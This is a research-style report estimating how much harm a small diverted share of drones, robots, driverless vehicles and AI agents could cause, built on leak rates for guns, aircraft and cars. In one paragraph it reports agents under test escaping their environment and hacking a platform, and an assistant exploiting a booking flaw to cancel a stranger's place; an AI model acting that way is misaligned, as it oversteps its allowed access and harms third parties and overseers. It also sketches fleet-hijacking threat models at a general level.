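# How much harm a small diverted share of deployed autonomous systems can do

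## What diversion means and how to estimate its harm

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without step-by-step human control. The term covers some drones, warehouse and household robots, driverless vehicles, and AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to complete multi-step tasks. Armies, companies and private people use large numbers of these systems, and a few end up with thieves, insurgents, hackers or enemy soldiers. Arms trade researchers call this diversion and have long studied it in rifles and ammunition. Diversion of autonomous systems is a concern partly because a tiny share of a fleet of millions is still thousands of systems, and partly because one person may be able to run many of them at once.

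### How large the fleets are

A fleet here means all units of a given system in lawful use at one time. The clearest recent figures for military drones come from Ukraine, but they cover production, not fleet size. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts FPV output for 2026 at 8 to 9 million. Long-range drones are far scarcer. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) gives an average of 300 a day, or roughly 110,000 a year.

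Drone deliveries to the Ukrainian defence ministry's procurement agency in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). That is an increase of almost 270%, not the 370% in the headline. The figure also covers only what one agency received, which may differ from what the factories made.

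None of these numbers is a fleet size. An FPV attack drone usually flies one mission, so the number in lawful hands on a given day equals yearly output multiplied by the average time, in years, between factory and loss. Assuming that time is one month, output of 10 million a year would mean a fleet of about 830,000. Many of these drones are not strictly autonomous, because a pilot flies them, but they still matter to the estimate because new software may remove the need for the pilot. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks states in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* to make sure that nobody can easily convert remotely piloted weapons in this way.

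Public totals for robots and driverless cars are coarser. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, puts the number of robots in use worldwide in the millions, counting driverless cars, drones, and household and business robots together. Its projections rest on market and sales data, so they too track units sold more closely than units in use. It gives no separate count of humanoids or driverless cars. In September 2025, it described the humanoid market as still nascent, with many of its leading firms in China. An estimate for humanoids alone needs a more specific starting number.

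AI agents are the hardest to count because one user can start dozens in an afternoon, and each ends with its task. The "billions" of agents in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* are a prediction about the near future. Vermeer and colleagues cite more than 300 million monthly users of AI tools in 2024, but that figure is well out of date and is a count of people, not agents. It is often more useful to count accounts or copies of the model, because those are what a thief can take.

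### Four routes out of lawful hands

The standard definition of diversion comes from research on guns. Small Arms Survey's *Arsenals Adrift*, a chapter of its 2008 yearbook, defines it as the "unauthorized transfer" of weapons or ammunition from lawful users' stocks to the illegal trade. The chapter distinguishes between state and civilian stocks, and between low-order cases, such as a soldier selling his rifle locally, and high-order ones, such as officials arranging a large shipment abroad or crowds emptying a state's depots after it collapses.

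That wording covers only objects that leave a stock. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, and a hacker who takes over a delivery robot may never touch it. The estimate therefore needs a wider definition, in which diversion occurs when a system, or control over it, passes from its lawful holder to someone not entitled to it. This can happen in four ways.

- Theft or capture. Someone takes the machine from a warehouse, a street or a battlefield. The lawful holder has one unit fewer and usually finds out.
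- Corrupt sale. An insider sells what he was supposed to guard and alters the records. The Small Arms Survey mentions Russian supply officers in Chechnya, implicated in writing weapons off as destroyed and then selling them.
- Copying. This route exists only for software and for the data that unlock it, such as model parameters and passwords. The owner still has everything he had before and may notice nothing.
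- Hijacking in place. The machine stays in the home, car park or factory, and someone else gives it orders. Vermeer and colleagues compare such a robot to an insider threat.

Investigators often cannot tell which route a weapon took. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones and traces them to their makers, had recorded 11,093 cases of diversion by 2018 but could identify the point of diversion in only 1,072 of them (*Typology of Diversion*, 2018).

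### Boundary cases

Diversion has no internationally agreed definition, as Conflict Armament Research notes, and the choice of definition can change the count a lot. In a report to Congress covering April to June 2026, US inspectors general wrote that the US military's European Command knew of no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of American weapons in Ukraine (Lead IG, 2026). They also explained that battlefield capture and loss do not count as illicit diversion. Conflict Armament Research does count capture, and found it to be the most common type, accounting for 321 of the 1,072 traced cases, or 30%. Its sample depends on where investigators could get access, so the 30% can't be generalized to weapons worldwide. The two bodies also have different purposes. American monitors want to know whether Ukraine kept its agreements, while Conflict Armament Research wants to know how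 an armed group got its guns.

The estimate includes battlefield capture, because a captured drone can do the same damage as a stolen one. But the captor is often an army with plenty of its own drones. In that case the added harm, meaning the harm beyond what the captor could have done with tools it could get anyway, may be close to zero.

A harder case is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that circles over an area before it strikes. Russell cites it as a weapon that non-state actors can get from the manufacturer, STM, and writes that, according to the UN, such actors received Kargus and used them in Libya in 2020. But the UN's panel of experts on Libya (United Nations, 2021) lists the drone among the weapons that supported forces affiliated with the Government of National Accord, the internationally recognised government in Tripoli. The panel lists Turkey, not STM, as responsible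 for the transfer, which broke a Security Council arms embargo. Some units that fought for Tripoli were militias, which may be what Russell had in mind, but a sale by STM to a militia does not match the panel's account.

The panel also wrote that operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link to the operator. It described convoys under attack from larger remotely operated drones "or" from autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, so it is unclear whether a Kargu-2 picked its own target in any particular strike.

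If STM had sold the drones to a militia without its government's knowledge, the sale would count as corrupt. A government arming an ally is a different case, and the estimate leaves it out. The number of weapons a government sends depends on policy and has no steady relation to fleet size, so it can't be estimated by multiplying fleet size by a rate. Conflict Armament Research classifies 22% of its traced cases as state-sponsored diversion, and anyone who uses its figures for this kind of estimate has to subtract those cases.

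A customer may also misuse his own account, for example by having an AI agent write fraudulent messages. Saferworld's *Preventing diversion of small arms and light weapons* refers to diversion to "unauthorised users or uses", and "uses" would cover this case. The narrower definition does not, because nothing has changed hands. The estimate excludes such customers because their number depends on who signs up and what the provider lets through, and records of stolen guns or aircraft can't be used to estimate either. It does count accounts that someone steals, or opens under a false identity to get round a ban. The estimate therefore covers only part of the misuse of AI, and ordinary customers may do much of the harm involving AI agents.

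An agent can also do damage while its owner still has it. Axios reported that in 2026 agents under test at OpenAI left their test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Australian's personal assistant used a flaw in a gym's booking system to cancel a stranger's place. The estimate leaves these incidents out because nobody had taken the agents from their owners, and the harm came from how the agents pursued goals their owners had set.

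### The argument for alarm

The case for worrying about diversion at scale needs five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Some share of any large fleet passes to people not entitled to it. Stock audits, police reports of theft, and serial numbers from recovered weapons can test this.
2. The share does not fall as the fleet grows. A test needs loss rates for the same kind of system at several fleet sizes, over a run of years.
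3. Diverted units still work for their new holders. The evidence is technical: examinations of recovered units, and records of how often thieves get past locks or past revocation, which is the remote disabling of a unit, account or key by its maker or owner.
4. A few units can do great harm. Attack records can show the damage per unit, but only a comparison with the attacker's other options shows the added harm.
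5. Defences do not keep pace. Interception rates and detection times would show this, if someone tracked them while the number of attacks rose.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, though measured leakage rates differ widely between countries and kinds of stock. The argument depends on the second premise more than it seems to. If a country has a fixed number of thieves, each of whom steals a fixed number of drones a year, a fleet ten times as large loses as many drones as before, and the diversion rate drops to a tenth. If the rate fell with the square root of fleet size, tenfold growth would roughly triple the losses. The number of diverted units grows at least as fast as the fleet only if the rate stays constant or rises.

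Russell's position on the fourth premise is more careful than the slogan about "a few". He expects small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons to pose much the same threat as small numbers of remotely piloted ones, with deaths in an attack on civilians perhaps rising from tens to hundreds. He adds that assassination could become a bigger problem, because defenders can't jam or trace a weapon that has no communication link. His main fear is of swarms, with tens of thousands and eventually millions of casualties. This forecast concerns very large numbers of weapons in one attacker's hands. The fourth premise should therefore be read to mean that a small share of a fleet may be enough if that share still amounts to many machines.

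Home-made weapons also reduce how much harm diversion adds. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts autonomous weapons into home-made systems, military systems for sale, and expensive specialised systems that only a few states can build. It rates home-made systems as the biggest proliferation risk involving non-state groups, because the parts, software and know-how are widely available. It also describes them as fragile and individually of limited effect against modern armies. A group that can build its own drones gains less from stealing one, so the estimate should count only the harm beyond what the group could do with drones it built itself.

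Vermeer and colleagues support the fifth premise by arguing that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them and protect the public. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one security patch can reach a million machines and a regulator does not need one inspector per robot. The risk depends on whether the patch is released and reaches the machines before an attacker exploits the flaw.

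### The formula and an invented example

Each premise corresponds to part of a simple product:

effective hostile units = fleet size × diversion rate × usable share × share not stopped

harm = effective hostile units × harm per unit

The diversion rate is the share of the fleet diverted in one year. The usable share is the share of diverted units that the new holder can use for their own purposes. "Not stopped" means that nobody seizes, disables or shoots down the unit before its first hostile use. Harm per unit is the expected damage that such a unit then does until someone stops it. Separating "not stopped" from harm per unit avoids counting the same defence twice.

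The numbers in this example are invented. If 0.1% of a fleet of 10 million units is diverted each year, that is 10,000 units. If new holders can use 20% of them, 2,000 remain, and if defenders stop half of those in time, 1,000 effective hostile units are left. The 0.1% rate has some basis in data on guns. The Small Arms Survey suggests that theft from civilian owners may account for as many as 1 in every 1,000 weapons, but drones and robots may be diverted at a different rate.

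Errors in the four factors also multiply. If the true values were all double the invented ones, the answer would be 16,000, and if they were all half, it would be about 60.

The 1,000 is also a yearly inflow, so the number in circulation depends on how long each unit lasts. A drone that explodes on its first flight leaves circulation at once. Guns last for decades, and Conflict Armament Research found recently diverted weapons that dated from the 1940s. A copied program does not wear out, though it can become obsolete.

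Harm per unit is an average, so it doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. Suppose that each year one unit in a hundred kills one person and the rest kill nobody. The 1,000 units then cause ten deaths a year. If instead one unit in 10,000 kills a hundred people, the expected toll is still ten a year, but the deaths come a hundred at a time, about once a decade. A government would prepare for that quite differently.

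### When the product misleads

The formula assumes that units are separate, are diverted one at a time, and act alone. This is fairly accurate for rifles, but autonomous systems can break the assumption in three ways, each of which can make the formula's result badly wrong.

When a system can be copied, the number of hostile units no longer depends on fleet size. A thief who takes the parameters of one AI model can run as many copies as his computers allow, so a single theft may yield one hostile agent or a hundred thousand. A diversion rate per unit therefore has little meaning. A better estimate multiplies the number of leaks per year by the number of copies each thief's hardware can run.

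In a mass hijacking, one attacker takes control of many units at once through a flaw or an update channel that they share. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. If thieves take units independently from the invented fleet of 10 million at 0.1% a year, losses will fall between 9,700 and 10,300 in almost every year. If the threat is instead a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that someone finds a flaw that opens the entire fleet, the average loss is still 10,000 units a year, but the attacker gets all 10 million in one year out of 1,000 and none in the rest. The other factors change too. A hijacker who controls the maker's own update channel can probably use nearly every unit and may be able to block the revocation order that would have stopped them.

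Units that attack together can do more harm than the same units attacking separately. If a site's defences can stop 20 drones at a time (another invented figure), they will stop all of 1,000 drones that come in fifty separate raids of 20, but 980 will get through if all 1,000 come at once. The share that gets through rises from zero to 98%, even though the number of drones and the quality of the defences stay the same. Combining different kinds of machines can also make an attack more harmful. Vermeer and colleagues outline a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in which some hijacked vehicles block the roads against emergency services while other machines damage fuel tanks.

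Autonomy matters most here because it removes the limit Russell points out, that a small group can fly only as many piloted drones as it has pilots. The opposite error is also possible, because a formula calibrated on swarm attacks would overstate the danger if a thousand unrelated thieves each stole one drone and never formed a swarm. An estimate therefore needs to give both the total and the largest number of working units that any one hostile actor controls.

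## What share of weapons leaks from official and private stocks

The longest record for estimating the diversion rate is for guns, because armies, police forces and researchers have counted lost guns for decades. But few published figures are yearly rates. In northern Kenya, for example, the Small Arms Survey attributes around 40% of the illicit ammunition of one common rifle calibre to the country's security forces. That is a share of the black market, and the share of the forces' ammunition that leaked could be far smaller.

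### Measured rates for guns

The Small Arms Survey estimates that 650,000 civilian guns are diverted each year. It took a yearly rate of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) from data on ten countries and applied it to a world total of about 650 million civilian guns. The extrapolation is rough, since the ten countries may not be typical. The rate is also based on thefts, so it probably leaves out straw purchases, in which someone with a clean record buys a new gun for a person legally barred from owning one.

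Many of these thefts are ordinary burglaries. The Small Arms Survey cites an Australian study of guns stolen between February and July 2004, which found that more than 70% came from homes and 58% were taken along with other goods. In 40% of cases the thieves took only guns and ammunition, so those thieves may have come for the guns.

Armies with good armouries lose a much smaller share. The Associated Press counted at least 1,900 US military firearms lost or stolen during the 2010s, or about 190 a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why are US military weapons going missing?* A Pentagon spokesman put the stock at "several million", and *Trickle and Torrent*, a chapter of the Small Arms Survey's 2006 yearbook, lists 3,054,553 firearms for the US military in 2002–05. That figure gives a yearly loss rate of about 0.006%, or 1 gun in 16,000.

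The AP figure is a minimum. The Air Force released no data and the Army suppressed its own for years, so reporters built a database from criminal case files, small-arms registries and internal memos. These records also miss thefts that nobody has noticed. In Afghanistan, someone stole 65 pistols from an Army container, and weeks passed before anyone found the empty boxes. A senior Army police official at first cited records of a few hundred missing guns, while an internal Army analysis had counted 1,303. Army officials replied that the 1,303 included some recovered guns and perhaps some duplicates, so some errors make the count too high. AP also excluded combat losses where it could, but this estimate would include them. Even if the true number were five times AP's, the rate would be about 0.03%, less than a third of the civilian figure.

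The police force of Papua New Guinea is at the other extreme. A 2004 audit estimated that around 30% of its small arms had gone to the illicit market, and the Small Arms Survey describes poor inventories and loosely supervised officers. The authorities responded by giving weapon safes to the smaller police stations, but thieves stole many of them.

The stock was small, at 4,800 guns in 2004 according to Small Arms Survey data, so a 30% loss means about 1,400 guns, or about 2,100 if the 4,800 were what remained after the losses. More importantly, the 30% is a running total with no stated starting date. If the losses built up steadily over ten years, the yearly rate would be about 3.5%, and over twenty years about 1.8%. Either rate is hundreds of times the American one, so averaging it with the American rate would give a figure that fits neither force.

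These are all cases of low-order diversion. High-order diversion can empty a stockpile faster. The Small Arms Survey cites an estimate that Ukraine's military stocks were worth $89 billion in 1992 and that around $32 billion had been stolen by 1998, much of it resold abroad. That is 36% in six years, or about 7% a year. The figure is by value and covers every kind of military equipment, so it can't be compared directly with counts of guns. Theft on this scale requires senior officials who control both the goods and the paperwork. In Cambodia in the 1990s, officers sold the entire armouries of units that existed only on paper.

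### Missing records and missing weapons

Some of the largest numbers in the debate do not measure diversion. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that the Pentagon and the multinational force in Iraq could not account for more than 190,000 weapons they had reportedly issued to Iraqi forces between June 2004 and September 2005. People often put the unaccounted-for share at about 30%, but neither the Small Arms Survey nor Stars and Stripes gives the total used to calculate it.

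Poor record-keeping was part of the cause. Stars and Stripes reported that the American training command kept no central record of the equipment it handed out before December 2005, and did not consistently collect papers showing what had arrived, when, and with which Iraqi unit. A rifle missing from those records might have been with its assigned soldier, in a depot, destroyed in battle, or for sale in a market. Some weapons were certainly lost or diverted. The Small Arms Survey, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, describes entire arsenals diverted on the way from one authority to another.

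Diversion could have exceeded the 190,000, because a soldier can sell a rifle whose paperwork is in order. A later GAO audit of Afghanistan found incomplete records for 87,000 of 242,000 weapons, or 36%, and diversion there could also have exceeded the number with incomplete records.

Suppliers use end-use monitoring to check that exported weapons are still where they should be. The Pentagon runs a stricter form for its most sensitive exports, in which staff are supposed to count each item by serial number. An item is overdue if nobody counts it within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of the previous count. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the share of these items in Ukraine that were overdue fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024. The monitored items include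 small Switchblade attack drones, Javelin anti-tank missiles and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles.

This was a real improvement in record-keeping, mainly because Ukrainian forces began sending in quarterly inventories, which gave the Americans information on thousands more items. But the 60% did not measure theft. About two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had reached Ukraine in 2022, and 91% of those had never been counted. Over half of the uncounted items were expendable, such as missiles, and the inspector general judged that Ukrainian troops had probably fired many of them.

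The overdue share could have fallen to 12% without any fall in leakage. When Ukraine reports an item as lost, destroyed or fired, American staff move it to an inactive list and it no longer counts as overdue. "Lost" means that the item is missing and not known to have been destroyed, so reporting missing missiles as lost lowers the overdue share even though they are still missing. Some reports also overstated losses. Ukrainian forces had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended and later found them on hand. The database also held no inventory data for 30% of the items that other countries had passed on to Ukraine with American permission.

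In Israel, the share of items under enhanced monitoring that had records fell from 69% before the war in Gaza to 44% in November 2024, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report described by Noury, a reporter for *Defense News*. Officials could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions, largely because Israeli forces had already put much of the equipment to use. The investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions, and warned that adversaries could acquire the weapons. The missing records are a reason for concern, but they do not mean that 56% of the items had leaked, just as they did not mean that 60% of Ukraine's had.

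### Testing the official assurance on Ukraine

The US European Command says it knows of no credible evidence of illicit diversion in Ukraine, but this leaves out battlefield capture. Kryzhanivska (2024) counts capture by Russian forces as diversion, and describes it as not widespread but useful to Russia in its hybrid warfare. Every loss that Ukraine reported happened in combat, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026). But American staff have limited means of checking. The State Department bureau that supplies Ukraine's law enforcement agencies can't send its people close to the front, and it has had no outside monitor since March 2023.

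Independent researchers have also looked for leaks among the weapons that Ukrainian police seize. In October 2023, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN put the diverted share of Ukraine's arms imports at 20%. At that rate, large numbers of Western weapons should have reached the black market. *Weapons Compass* (Schroeder, Fedirko and colleagues, 2025) examined official reports and photographs of 2,587 seizures from 2023 and 2024. Of the 4,129 grenades whose model the researchers could identify, 437, or 11%, were Western. Forty-six seizures contained ten or more grenades of the same model, as one would expect if someone were selling whole crates from a depot. Only two of those seizures involved Western grenades. In the photographs, the researchers found one Western anti-tank missile and no Western shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.

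The data support their conclusion that there was no evidence of large-scale, systematic diversion, but this doesn't rule out diversion on a smaller scale. Western grenades turned up in every region for which they had government data. Court documents from the same two years mention Western portable missiles or their parts in five cases. One involved a single Javelin, which is on the American list for enhanced monitoring. Some of these weapons may have come from the battlefield, in which case they wouldn't count as diverted under the American definition. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, has described one serviceman, officially missing in action since February 2025, who was trying to set up a trade in "trophy" weapons. Seizures also can't be used to calculate a diversion rate, because nobody knows what share of leaked weapons the police find, and the many older Soviet weapons already in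 the country lower the Western share of seizures.

Ukraine's own registers contain far larger numbers. Opendatabot's *Nearly half a million weapons have been lost or stolen in Ukraine* (2025) reports 491,426 weapons lost or stolen since the full-scale invasion began, up from 270,945 in its *The number of lost and stolen weapons in Ukraine* (2024). Assault rifles account for over 149,000 of the newer total and hunting rifles for more than 135,000, so the register mixes military and civilian weapons. Only 6% of the entries are thefts. The rest are losses, which can include a rifle buried under a collapsed house or one that its owner sold and then reported missing.

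Late paperwork may also explain part of the rise in the count. Belinsky's 2026 Facebook post, *More than 1.1 million firearms are currently wanted in Ukraine*, cites the interior ministry and puts the total since the invasion at 780,000. It adds that some entries concern weapons that went missing in 2022. A social media post is weak evidence for the total, but delays in recording losses would be unsurprising in a country at war.

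A rate can be calculated for weapons registered to private citizens. Ukraine's National Police recorded 2,468 thefts and 283,729 losses between January 2023 and late April 2026, according to Censor.NET's *More than 280,000 cases of lost firearms have been recorded in Ukraine*. Kravchenko's *Over 1.16 million weapons have been registered in Ukraine* gives the total registered as of 1 April 2026. Each year, about 0.06% of registered weapons are stolen, close to the Small Arms Survey's 0.1% for ten countries, and about 7.4% are lost. The diversion rate could therefore vary by a factor of more than a hundred depending on how many of the "lost" guns somebody else now has, which the register does not record.

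Both rates are approximate, because the number of registered weapons probably changed over those three years and the police figures include "special equipment" as well as guns. The rates also leave out unregistered weapons. According to Bukvy's *Ukrainians may have up to 5 million unregistered firearms*, a deputy interior minister estimated that there were 2 to 5 million of these and said an exact count was impossible.

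The war may be holding leakage down. Florquin, a researcher at the Small Arms Survey, told The Kyiv Independent that the front line draws in weapons that might otherwise have gone to criminals or abroad. A ceasefire could change that. Galeotti and Arutunyan (2023), in *Peace and Proliferation*, observe that when wars end, weapons tend to flow out to criminal and insurgent groups. If so, Ukraine's wartime figures are a poor guide to what will happen to its remaining weapons, including drones, once soldiers no longer need them.

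### Pilfering and collapse

When a state or its army collapses, the losses are much larger. The Small Arms Survey reports that looters took 640,000 small arms from Albanian government arsenals in 1997 and an estimated 4.2 million in Iraq in 2003. When South Vietnam fell in 1975, more than 2.1 million American-supplied small arms passed to North Vietnam, and they kept appearing around the world for over a decade.

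Ordinary theft would take decades or centuries to match these losses. At 0.1% a year, thieves would take 640 guns a year from a stock of 640,000, and would need 1,000 years to match Albania's losses in 1997, assuming that the army replaced the stolen guns. At 3.5% a year, the higher of the two rates for Papua New Guinea, it would take 29 years. Russia's defence ministry reported the loss of 66,679 "rifled arms" in 2004. Even at that rate, it would take 63 years to match Iraq's losses in 2003.

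The Small Arms Survey later wrote that the release of those Iraqi guns was technically not diversion, because Iraqi law did not forbid people to own military weapons. This makes little difference to an estimate of harm, since attackers went on to use former state weapons in shootings, roadside bombings and missile attacks on civilian airliners. The danger also continued after the first days of looting. US officials estimated that Iraq had between 540,000 and 900,000 tonnes of ammunition and explosives at around 130 sites in autumn 2003, and by December coalition forces had partly secured only 227,000 tonnes.

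Afghanistan in 2021 shows that good records do little to keep weapons secure when a government collapses. GAO had criticised the Pentagon for incomplete records on 36% of the weapons it examined there. But when the government fell, the Taliban took over the army's stores and could get weapons with complete records as easily as those without.

Collapses greatly raise the average leak rate. South Vietnam, Albania and Iraq together released about 6.9 million guns between 1975 and 2003, about 60% of them from one country in one year. The Small Arms Survey estimated that there were roughly 200 million military firearms worldwide in 2006. As a rough calculation, the three countries released about 0.12% of that stock a year over the 29 years, nearly 20 times the rate from AP's count.

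The same chapter also mentions the looting of arsenals in Uganda in 1979 and Somalia in 1991, which makes five collapses in 29 years. With nearly 200 states, an average state's chance of such a collapse was about 1 in 1,100 a year. This estimate is probably too low, because the chapter gives examples, not a full list. The risk is also much greater for a weak state than for a stable one such as Norway.

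If an army loses 0.006% of its guns to pilfering each year and also has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of collapsing and losing all of them, its expected loss is about 0.106% a year, and 94% of that comes from the possible collapse. But 98 out of 100 such armies would get through twenty years without collapsing, and an auditor who examined their records would report 0.006% and miss nearly all of the risk. Planning for 0.106% every year would also be wrong, because that figure is about 18 times too high for a normal year and almost 1,000 times too low for the year of a collapse. It is better to estimate the two separately, using a yearly rate for pilfering and a probability and size for collapse.

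Looted weapons also stay in use for a long time. After the Matheniko, a group of Karimojong herders in northern Uganda, overran an army barracks in 1979, they had an estimated 60,000 assault rifles. According to the Small Arms Survey, many of those rifles were still being used nearly thirty years later in violence that killed hundreds of people a year. Drones and robots probably won't last that long, because they need batteries, spare parts and often software from the maker.

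### Whether the rate changes as stocks grow

None of the gun figures cover one kind of weapon under one owner at several stock sizes, so they can't be used to directly test the premise that the diversion rate stays the same as a fleet grows. Comparing countries is misleading. The US military has over 600 times as many guns as the police of Papua New Guinea and loses a far smaller share of them, but the obvious explanation is better armouries and closer supervision, not the size of the stock.

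The effects of dispersing weapons are better documented. The Small Arms Survey argues that oversight tends to weaken as weapons move from large depots to smaller units, because few people keep the records and few superiors check them. In several Pacific states, a researcher found hundreds of assault rifles behind single doors with single padlocks. In Liberia in 2003, monitors found four anti-aircraft missiles in a shed that had no guards, according to a US official. Weapons can also leak when they are issued to individuals. In Uganda, 86 of 872 newly recruited militiamen (about 10%) ran off with their guns while still in training.

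Dispersal reduces the risk of losing many weapons at once. The Small Arms Survey considers police forces less exposed than armies to catastrophic loss because they usually issue most of their guns permanently to officers, though it considers them more exposed to petty theft. A million household robots in a million homes would likewise be hard to loot in a week, although mass hijacking would still be possible.

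Rapid growth in stocks also seems to weaken record-keeping, though not always. In Iraq, officials told GAO that the need to equip local forces quickly had limited their ability to keep proper accounts. In Israel, record-keeping got worse as wartime deliveries surged. In Ukraine, however, the number of American items under enhanced monitoring grew by about 64% between June 2023 and May 2024, while the overdue share fell by four-fifths because the two armies had set up a new reporting system. All three cases concern records, so they are only indirect evidence about leakage.

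A constant rate is easiest to justify for theft from homes. If burglars mostly take guns they happen to find, and new guns go to households much like those that already own them, then doubling the number of guns should roughly double the number stolen. But in 40% of the Australian cases, thieves took only guns and ammunition, which suggests that some were looking for guns. Such thieves may need only a certain number, and once they have enough, further growth in ownership would lower the rate.

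On this evidence, a constant leak rate is a reasonable starting assumption for a fleet that grows under the same kind of custody. If growth also moves machines from guarded depots to small units, shops and homes, the rate should go up. In the United States, the rate for weapons in private homes is about sixteen times the rate for those in armouries.

### Matching autonomous systems to types of custody

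Large military drones and ground robots kept in depots resemble rifles in an armoury, since they have serial numbers and somebody is responsible for counting them. Household robots and hobby drones are closer to privately owned guns, although a burglar may have less use for a heavy robot than for a pistol. Delivery robots and driverless taxis fit these comparisons less well. They operate unguarded in public, which makes theft easier, but they transmit their position, so the owner soon knows if one is missing. The civilian rate is probably the best starting point for them until data on vehicles are available.

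Small FPV attack drones are more like ammunition than rifles, because armies issue them in bulk and don't expect them back. The Small Arms Survey points out that ammunition is easy to divert where soldiers don't have to account for what they fire, and that for the same reason nobody knows the scale of the losses in many countries. Even expensive missiles can go unaccounted for in this way. American staff told the DoD Inspector General that Ukrainian forces did not track the firing of Javelins and Stingers by serial number in 2022 and 2023. A soldier who reported an FPV drone as flown and lost, and then sold it, would be hard to catch.

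None of the leak rates for guns suits AI agents, because thieves can copy the agents. The table applies each rate to a hypothetical fleet of 10 million physical machines.

| Type of custody | Share lost | Loss from 10 million units | Closest autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded armouries with regular counts (US military, 2010s; The Christian Science Monitor) | At least 0.006% a year | At least 600 a year | Large military drones and ground robots in depots |
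| Private homes and vehicles (ten countries; Small Arms Survey) | About 0.1% a year | 10,000 a year | Household robots, hobby drones, private driverless cars; with less confidence, delivery robots and driverless taxis |
| Private owners in wartime (Ukraine, 2023–26; *More than 280,000 cases of lost firearms have been recorded in Ukraine* and Kravchenko) | 0.06% stolen and 7.4% lost a year | 6,400 stolen and 740,000 lost a year | Civilian drones and robots in a war zone |
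| Small, poorly supervised posts (Papua New Guinea police, 2004; Small Arms Survey) | About 30% in total; 1.8–3.5% a year if over 10–20 years | 180,000–350,000 a year | Reusable drones issued to small military or police units |
| Ammunition issued without records of use | Unknown | Unknown | FPV attack drones |
| Stocks under corrupt senior officials (Ukraine, 1992–98; Small Arms Survey) | 36% by value in six years, or about 7% a year | 700,000 a year | Surplus military drones after a war |
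| Arsenals of a collapsing state (Albania 1997, Iraq 2003; Small Arms Survey) | Up to the whole stock at once | Up to 10 million at once | Any national stock of military drones or robots |

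## How often aircraft, vehicles and drones are stolen or captured

Civil aircraft are a better guide than guns to how often a machine that is expensive, traceable and hard to operate is diverted. Guns are small, easy to hide and easy to use, so their diversion rates may not apply to such a machine. Cars are a useful comparison because almost any adult can drive one and thieves can readily sell them whole or in parts.

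### Theft rates for aircraft and cars

The best counts of stolen aircraft are American and cover general aviation, which is nearly all civil flying except scheduled airlines and large cargo carriers. The Congressional Research Service's *Securing General Aviation* (2009) puts the fleet at 224,400 aircraft in 2005. Thieves took 11 that year, according to AVweb's *Stolen In 2005* (2006), which uses figures from the Aviation Crime Prevention Institute. That is about 1 aircraft in 20,000 (0.005%), close to the rate at which the US military loses guns. *Aircraft stolen from hangar at Frederick, Md., airport* (Miller, 2009) gives the institute's later counts, which were 8 in 2006, 3 in 2007, 5 in 2008 and 7 in 2009. If the fleet stayed the same size, an average of about 1 in 39,000 was stolen each year over those four years.

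With so few thefts, a handful of errors would change the rate a lot. Some of the aircraft stolen in 2005 disappeared in Mexico, the Bahamas or South Africa and may not have belonged to the American fleet. Airport records are also incomplete. GAO's *General Aviation* reports that airport officials could not document all the security breaches they described. The American fleet still numbered more than 214,000 in 2023, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), but a current rate would need a newer count of thefts.

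Cars are stolen far more often than aircraft. Thieves stole 659,880 vehicles in the United States in 2025, according to insurance industry data reported by Carrier Management (2026), and the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026) counts 298 million registered vehicles in 2024. The yearly theft rate is therefore about 0.22%, or 1 in 450, which is 45 times the aircraft rate for 2005 and about 85 times the average for 2006–09. Figures from the same year would probably show a wider gap, because car theft in 2025 was at its lowest in decades.

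Both records are evidence against the premise that the diversion rate stays constant as a fleet grows. The number of registered vehicles rose by 5% in 2024, while thefts fell by 17% that year and by another 23% in 2025. The National Insurance Crime Bureau attributes the decline to prevention by police, carmakers, insurers and itself, so it is not a neutral judge of the cause. Aviation Week's *Stolen and Burgled Aircraft Are Down from 1995* gives 27 aircraft thefts for 1995 and 24 for 1996. Aircraft thefts fell even further than vehicle thefts, to a ninth of the 1995 total by 2007, although the fleet had not shrunk. The records show that causes other than growth can change the rate several-fold within a decade or so, but not that growth itself lowers it.

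Thieves also keep far fewer cars than they take. Of the 133,372 vehicles stolen in California in 2025, 84% were recovered, and more than half of those were returned to their owners in drivable condition, according to the California Highway Patrol (2026). If the recovery rate were the same nationwide, thieves would keep about 1 in 2,800 registered vehicles each year. Whether to use the rate for all thefts or only for unrecovered vehicles depends on how long the new holder needs the machine. A smuggler may need a vehicle for months, so only an unrecovered one would do, but an attacker who needs one for an afternoon could use almost any stolen vehicle.

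### The best-documented cases

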